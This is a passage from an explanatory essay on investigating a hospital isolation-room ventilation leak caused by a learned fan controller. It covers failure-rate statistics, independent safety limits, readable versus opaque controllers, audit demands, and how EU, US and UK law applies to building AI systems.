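But training doesn't pick rules at random, so the counting argument shows only that nobody can promise a readable account in advance. The optimists have the better case when the task is to explain a single decision, because investigators need only the region that contains the inputs at 02:10 and perhaps its neighbours. The pessimists have the better case when the task is to explain everything a large controller might do, although a computer may still be able to check a specific claim, such as "the fan never runs below 70 per cent when the sensor works", without anyone understanding the whole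 rule.

### From one failure to the next

Even with a complete explanation of the leak at 02:10, the hospital would not know how often to expect another. That depends on how often sensors stick at high readings and whether other inputs can also make the policy slow the fan. For example, investigating the stuck sensor would not reveal what happens if a software update sends the price itself, say 5, where the policy expects 0 or 1. Even with a working sensor, the policy would then subtract 40 points, the fan would run at 40 per cent, and the room's pressure would rise to 5 Pa above the corridor's.

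Tian and Pearl distinguish necessity, which concerns one event, from *sufficiency*, which concerns the general tendency of one kind of event to produce another. For the random policy, the probability that the stuck sensor was necessary for the cut is at least 0.75. By their formula, the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that a stuck sensor would have produced a cut on an occasion when the sensor worked and the policy did not cut, is between 0.33 and 0.44. A factor that was probably necessary for one failure may therefore produce a failure less than half the time. Neither probability accounts for how often sensors stick.

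A single failure is weak evidence of how often failures happen. If failures are independent and the room had one in its first year, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate runs from one in 40 years to more than five a year.

After a repair, the hospital might hope to rely on a period without failures. If each decision independently has probability q of being unsafe, the chance of n safe decisions in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. To reject a rate of q with 95 per cent confidence, the hospital needs

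(1 − q)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or n of about 3 / q

The vendor might claim that the repaired controller will issue fewer than one unsafe command a year, or one in 105,120 decisions. Supporting that claim takes about 315,000 decisions without a failure, which is three years in one room. A first month without a failure, at 8,640 decisions, supports only a claim of fewer than one unsafe command every ten days.

The calculation assumes that future conditions resemble those in the record. A hundred identical rooms would produce 315,000 decisions in 11 days, but if no sensor stuck in that time, the record would contain no evidence about how the controller handles stuck sensors. Decisions are also not independent, since one sensor stuck for an hour can cause 12 unsafe commands, so it is better to count faults. To support a claim that the controller handles at least 99 per cent of sensor faults safely, the hospital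 would need a record of 299 faults, all handled safely. Engineers can simulate that many in a replay, but the result applies only to the kinds of fault they thought to simulate.

After retraining, the count of decisions without an unsafe command starts again from zero, unless someone shows that the new version behaves like the old one. A controller that changes every night makes only 288 decisions per version. Even if none of them is unsafe, that day of evidence supports only the claim that the version's rate of unsafe commands is below three a day.

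## What an explanation must be good enough for

The investigators' account of the leak will always have some gaps. Whether those gaps matter depends on how the hospital will use the account. The hospital has to make three decisions, which require different findings: whether the learned controller can run the fan again, who is responsible for the leak, and how to prevent another one.

| Use of the account | What the hospital must establish | What it can leave unexplained |
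|---|---|---|
| Restarting the controller | The room stays safe whatever the controller commands | Why the policy slowed the fan |
| Assigning responsibility | Who decided, approved or omitted what, what they knew, and whether it caused the leak | How the network computed 48 per cent, if a replay shows that it did |
| Preventing recurrence | What produced the behaviour, and where else it could occur | Who should pay |

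### Restarting without an explanation

Staff can run the fan at a fixed 80 per cent as soon as they have checked the motor and the gauge at the door. Putting the learned controller back in charge takes more evidence, but not necessarily an explanation. Suppose the controls contractor adds a minimum speed in the fan's own local controller, so that

speed sent to the motor = max(75, u)

where u is the policy's command. The fan then never runs below 75 per cent, which leaves at least 3.75 Pa of suction. Even if each point of fan speed changes suction by 0.30 Pa, the room keeps 3.5 Pa. A minimum of 70 per cent would be too low, because in that case it would leave only 2 Pa.

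This reasoning doesn't depend on how the policy chooses u, so it also applies to the version that the vendor trains next month. But it is unconfirmed until engineers test the fan. They should send commands of 48 per cent and zero, then send no command, and check each time that the motor's own meter shows 75 per cent. They should then hold the fan at 75 per cent and read the door gauge while colleagues open the door and change the corridor's ventilation. If both tests succeed, the hospital can justify a restart even though nobody knows why the policy responds to 9 Pa as it does.

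The fan uses somewhat more energy with the limit. When electricity is expensive and the sensor works, the policy outputs a fan speed of 72 per cent and the limit raises it to 75. In an ideal duct system, fan power rises with the cube of speed, so the saving in those hours, compared with running at 80 per cent, falls from about 27 per cent to 18.

### Responsibility and recurrence

A finding about responsibility has to survive a challenge from a company with money at stake. Dehghantanha and Homayoun's definition of AI forensics requires findings to hold up in court, before a regulator or in a contractual dispute. A replay from a file with a matching hash, the vendor's test records and the contracts would be more useful for this than a study of the network's internal units. The new minimum speed shows that the leak was easy to prevent, but not whose job it was to prevent it.

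Preventing recurrence requires the most from an explanation, because it concerns failures that haven't happened yet. The limit stops a low command from reversing the pressure in this room, but it doesn't protect other hospitals that run the same policy without one, or the vendor's next product if the developers train it in the same way. Preventing failures there requires finding out whether training without sensor faults produced the behaviour. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the conditions behind an incident with a software agent may never have existed during development or testing, which makes incident reports an important way to discover new risks. A sensor that stuck for the first time after installation is one such condition.

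These aims can conflict. A vendor that hurries to patch the policy so the hospital can restart it may destroy the version investigators need. Adding a limit outside the policy avoids this because the vendor doesn't have to change the original file.

### The argument against opaque controllers

Someone who wants to keep neural networks out of such buildings altogether could argue as follows:

1. A building whose failures can injure people needs those failures explained.
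2. Nobody can adequately explain the failures of an opaque policy.
3. Readable controllers perform well enough to replace opaque ones.
4. Such buildings should therefore not use opaque policies.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known defender of this position for high-stakes decisions in general. She argues that an explanation fitted to an opaque model afterwards must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, it could replace the model. Nobody knows in advance which cases it gets wrong. She also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate, at least where the inputs are meaningful quantities rather than raw images or sound. If she is right, those who want an opaque model should have to show that no readable one is good enough.

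Explanation is necessary in fewer cases than the argument implies. Hospitals replace a stuck sensor without finding out why it stuck, as long as the new one works and an alarm would reveal another fault. Similarly, the minimum fan speed justifies restarting the controller without an explanation of the failure. An explanation becomes necessary when the hospital or the vendor wants to prevent failures that limits like this one don't cover.

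Investigators who have the policy file can replay the decision at 02:10 and explain it quite well, even if they can't give a readable account of the whole policy. Rudin's point about explanations applies to surrogates, such as the tree that matched the isolation-room policy 99.99 per cent of the time and was wrong at 02:10, but not to a replay, which runs the policy itself. The claim that nobody can explain an opaque policy's failures is therefore too strong.

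Secrecy can also do more harm than complexity. If a vendor refuses to disclose a decision tree, the hospital can't read it any more than it could read a neural network. Readable rules don't prevent failures by themselves, as the closed dampers at Prineville showed.

### How well readable controllers perform

The evidence that readable controllers can replace neural networks in buildings comes mostly from simulation. An early example, *Go Beyond Black-box Policies* (An, Ding and Du, 2024), built decision trees that chose heating and cooling setpoints for a simulated five-zone building of 463 square metres in January. It started from a learned controller that predicted the building's temperature and searched at random for good setpoints. This controller's choices were erratic even when the weather was identical. At one moment of a simulated day, the highest and lowest heating setpoints (22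 °C and 15 °C) each had more than a 10 per cent chance of being chosen.

The researchers ran this search many times for each set of conditions, kept the most frequent choice, and fitted a tree to the results. They then compared how much energy the tree and an earlier learned controller each saved in a month relative to the building's default rules.

| City | Saved by earlier learned controller (kWh) | Saved by tree (kWh) | Nodes in tree | Estimated chance of staying comfortable |
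|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 129.6 | 149.6 | 1,199 | 94.6% |
| Tucson | 32.5 | 71.8 | 3,291 | 95.1% |

An and colleagues report that their method "saves 68.4% more energy". This figure averages a small improvement in savings in Pittsburgh with a large one in Tucson, and it does not measure the difference in total consumption. With both cities combined, the trees saved about 37 per cent more energy than the earlier controller.

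An engineer can follow the path for a single decision in a tree with 3,291 nodes, though some paths must contain at least 11 questions. Nobody will grasp the whole tree at once, but software can check it. An and colleagues required that the setpoint be below the room's temperature whenever the room is too warm, and above it whenever the room is too cold. Their program worked out which inputs lead to each final answer, tested the answer against these rules, and corrected 88 nodes in the Tucson tree. For rooms that start out comfortable, they could only estimate the chance that they would stay comfortable, using their learned model of the building. An isolation room that failed at the rates in the table would be unsafe at about 15 of its 288 decisions a day.

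The check also depends on the temperature reading being correct. If a sensor sticks at a warm value, a tree that satisfies the rules will keep cooling a cold room. But an engineer could have looked up how the tree responds to a reading of 9 Pa before approving it, which is the best argument for readable control in the hospital case.

More recent trees are much smaller. In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control Through Asymmetric Differentiable Decision Trees* (2025), Van Puyvelde, Zareh and Develder trained a neural network to control a simulated heat pump. The network chose among five power levels based on the hour, the indoor and outdoor temperatures, and the lowest comfortable temperature. They then grew a tree one question at a time, adding each where the tree's choices differed most from the network's. This avoids adding questions to branches where the tree is already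 accurate.

Van Puyvelde and colleagues tested trees with 3, 7, 15 and 31 questions on 14 days of data not used in training. With enough questions, the trees' daily rewards were close to the network's, and closer than those of same-size trees with equally long branches. The paper shows these results only in charts. It also assumes that smaller trees are easier to understand, without testing this on people. Daikin, which makes heat pumps, funded the research and employs one of the researchers.

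*Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (Hein, Limmer and Runkler, 2020) studies a problem outside building control. It compares eight ways of balancing a pole on a moving cart in simulation, using the same 10,000 recorded moves for each. The methods are scored by a penalty, so lower is better.

| Controller | Can people read it? | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Six or fewer if-then rules, learned | Yes | 2.69 |
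| Short equation, learned | Yes | 2.71 |
| Neural network, best of those tested | No | 2.83 |
| Conventional PID control, tuned by hand | Yes | 3.04 |
| Search using a learned model of the cart | No | 4.20 |

One of the equations found by Hein and colleagues multiplies the pole's angle, the cart's position and their two speeds by fixed numbers and adds the results. The search in the last row did far better than every other method on the learned model, with a penalty of 1.25, but did badly on the cart. These results support Rudin's claim for a task with four inputs, but are weaker evidence for a chiller plant with 50 inputs and 12 outputs. The trees fitted to networks in the Turin and Karlsruhe studies also lost a good deal of comfort or reward.

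For the isolation room, the readable alternative is a single line:

u = 80 − 8 × h

When the sensor works, this gives the same fan speed as the learned policy in every situation, and when the sensor sticks, it ignores the sensor. The hospital would lose nothing by using it. Protective functions are often this simple, and an owner should ask what a neural network would add before asking whether anyone can explain it.

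### Independent safety limits and how they fail

Even if all the premises were true, an opaque policy could still be acceptable, because safety could come from something other than understanding it. An *independent safety limit*, such as the minimum fan speed, is a fixed bound or interlock outside the learned controller that overrides its commands. Engineers might rely on such a limit because they can test one number at the motor more thoroughly than they can study a network, and they don't have to repeat the work after each retraining.

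Such limits can fail in several ways, some of them easy to miss:

- **It shares a faulty part.** A limit based on measured suction would have relied on the same stuck sensor.
- **The building changes.** If a worn door seal reduces suction at 80 per cent from 5 to 3.5 Pa, a fan speed of 75 per cent leaves only 2.25 Pa.
- **It limits the wrong thing.** If the learned controller also runs the fan that supplies air to the room, it can reverse the pressure by supplying too much, even with the exhaust fan at 75 per cent.
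- **Someone bypasses it.** A technician can switch the fan's drive to "Hand", and Uber switched off Volvo's automatic braking before the Tempe crash.
- **It hides other faults.** With the limit in place, the room would have stayed safe at 02:10, but the sensor could have remained stuck for months unless the system logged each correction and alerted staff.

The policy and the limit can also fail at the same time. Suppose the policy issues one dangerous command a year and the limit is not working 1 per cent of the time. If these events are independent, the room leaks about once a century. But if the same software update can disable the limit and corrupt one of the policy's inputs, the room may leak on the day of the update. Keeping the limit in separate equipment, with separate maintenance, makes this less likely.

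The argument against opaque controllers is strongest for smoke control, which is harder to protect this way because the safe command depends on where the fire is. A minimum fan speed that clears smoke from one staircase might pull it into another. The limit would need almost as much logic as the controller, and engineers would have to be able to read that logic.

### Whether human operators are any easier to explain

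Defenders of learned control sometimes argue that software shouldn't be held to a higher standard of explanation than people, who are opaque too. The hospital lets a technician set fan speeds without knowing how the technician's brain reaches a decision, and the reasons people give afterwards can be sincere but wrong. Employers rely on training, supervision and physical safeguards instead.

The reply does show that trust doesn't require a full account of how a decision-maker works. The policy is even easier to examine than a person in one respect, because investigators can rerun it a thousand times on the inputs from 02:10.

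But the hospital has good reasons to trust a technician that don't apply to the policy. A technician knows that the fan protects people in the corridor and would probably find 9 Pa suspicious. Technicians also make different mistakes at different times. If a vendor runs one policy in 100 rooms, an update that sends the price in the wrong form could slow all 100 fans within five minutes. The controller therefore needs tests and limits that a hospital might not require of a technician.

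### What an audit can demand

An auditor gains little by asking a vendor to "explain the model", because no test shows when the vendor has complied. These demands can be checked:

- a complete decision record for one past decision, chosen by the auditor;
- the policy's commands for readings that the room cannot produce, and for readings that stay perfectly steady;
- a test of every limit at the motor, in front of the auditor, with the controller sending its worst possible command;
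- a log of how often the limits have changed a command, and why;
- advance notice of each retrained version, with the same tests repeated before it takes control;
- a contractual right for an independent examiner to run the exact version after a failure.

The owner of a readable controller can ask for more, including the whole rule and a proof that the controller never breaks a stated bound when the sensors work. If the vendor refuses such a check, the owner loses much of the benefit of its readability.

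### Which building systems the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act places its main duties on companies that provide or use "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs an independent assessment before sale under certain EU product laws. It can also be high-risk if it has one of the uses that the Act lists. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the listed infrastructure uses are safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

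The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, amended the dates and the definition of a safety component. A safety component is now one that has a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. Software used solely to optimise performance or save energy doesn't count unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The preamble to the official text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), says that the provider's stated purpose determines whether a system has a safety function. A vendor could therefore describe the isolation-room policy as an energy product, but that label shouldn't decide whether the policy is a safety component, because its failure let infectious air out.

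Being a safety component is not enough, because the product or use must also be on the Act's lists. The following reading is plausible but not authoritative.

| System | Likely position | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation-room fan | Main duties probably don't apply | Fans come under machinery law, and hospital ventilation isn't a listed use |
| Smoke-control fans and dampers | Main duties probably don't apply | The Act's product list doesn't include construction products |
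| Data-centre cooling | Uncertain | Critical digital infrastructure is listed, but ordinary optimisation isn't a safety use |
| District heating | High-risk if the AI is a safety component | Heating supply is a listed use |
| Safety controls in lifts or gas boilers | High-risk if the product needs independent assessment | Both products are on the list |

The first row follows from the Omnibus, which moved machinery to a part of the list where the Act's duties on logging, use and incident reporting don't apply directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* (2026) instead requires the European Commission to add AI safety requirements to the machinery rules.

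According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) would classify a data-centre system as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, and would exclude functions aimed at optimisation. A cooling controller that both saves energy and prevents servers from overheating doesn't clearly belong in either category. The guidelines won't settle this finally, because they are not binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

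### What the Act requires, and from when

| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to log events automatically | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, 2 August 2028 for products |
| 19 | The provider keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | Same dates |
| 26 | The user follows instructions, monitors the system, keeps its own logs and reports serious incidents | Same dates |
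| 73 | The provider reports serious incidents to the authorities | 2 August 2026 |
| 86 | A person can ask for an explanation of certain decisions that affect them | 2 August 2026 |

Under the European Union's *Article 73*, an incident counts even if the system caused the harm only indirectly. The provider must report it after finding a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, a much lower standard than a court would require. The law firm Jones Walker (2025) lists deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. Until it has told the authorities, the provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes.

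These duties may have little practical effect yet. Article 73 already applies, but only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. An air leak might also fall outside the definition of a serious incident until somebody becomes seriously ill, which could take years with tuberculosis.

The guidance on serious incidents appears to be unfinished. The European Commission published a draft and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Comments closed on 7 November, and the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025) expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. A single search found no final version, which is only weak evidence that none exists.

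Article 86 won't help people who were in the corridor. It covers decisions about individuals in the uses the Act lists, such as a refusal of credit. A fan command isn't a decision about an individual, and the article expressly excludes critical infrastructure.

Older controllers may be exempt from the European Union's high-risk rules, which apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It isn't clear whether nightly retraining counts as a significant change.

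### Building-failure investigations in the United States and Britain

The US National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002 allows the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to investigate a building failure that caused, or had significant potential to cause, substantial loss of life. The Act isn't limited to structural collapse, and NIST has used it to investigate a nightclub fire. It could therefore cover a smoke-control failure that killed many people, and perhaps a ventilation failure on the same scale, but it is very unlikely to cover a leak from one isolation room. The investigators look for technical causes and recommend changes to standards. Their reports can't be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so the Act helps prevent future failures rather than assign responsibility for past ones.

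In England, mandatory occurrence reporting under the Building Safety Act 2022 covers structural failure and the spread of fire in higher-risk buildings. A failed smoke vent in a tall block of flats could qualify. Infectious air or a cooling failure wouldn't, unless it also created a structural or fire risk. Tall hospitals are covered during design and construction, but not once occupied.

### Who could make a vendor hand over the model

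Dehghantanha and Homayoun report that there is no standard way to make an AI provider disclose evidence to an outside investigator. Several authorities have partial powers to require this.

For a high-risk system, national market surveillance authorities can obtain the provider's documentation and its training and test data. They can obtain source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. Before certain products go on sale, a certifying body can also demand the trained model and its parameters under similar conditions. These powers don't help with the isolation room if its controller falls outside the rules.

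The Omnibus gave the EU's AI Office stronger powers. The office can order companies to provide access to their AI systems, explain those systems and keep data, and it can inspect company premises. It can impose penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover for each day of delay. But these powers mainly cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose AI model, and AI in very large online platforms. They exclude AI related to the products on the Act's list and safety components of critical infrastructure, the two categories under which a building controller is most likely to count as high-risk.

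A hospital might accidentally gain rights to information and technical access from its vendor. If it changes a system's purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk, the hospital legally becomes the provider, and the original vendor must supply documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access for testing. The vendor can avoid this duty by clearly specifying in advance that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system.

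Other powers come from outside AI law. NIST's investigators can issue subpoenas, and health and safety inspectors in Britain can require documents and take equipment away for examination. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence in a lawsuit. Under the EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, a court can presume a product was defective if the company refuses such an order. Those rules compensate individuals, so an infected nurse could use them but the hospital couldn't. If nobody has fallen ill yet, an EU hospital's contract with the vendor may be its only way to get the policy file.
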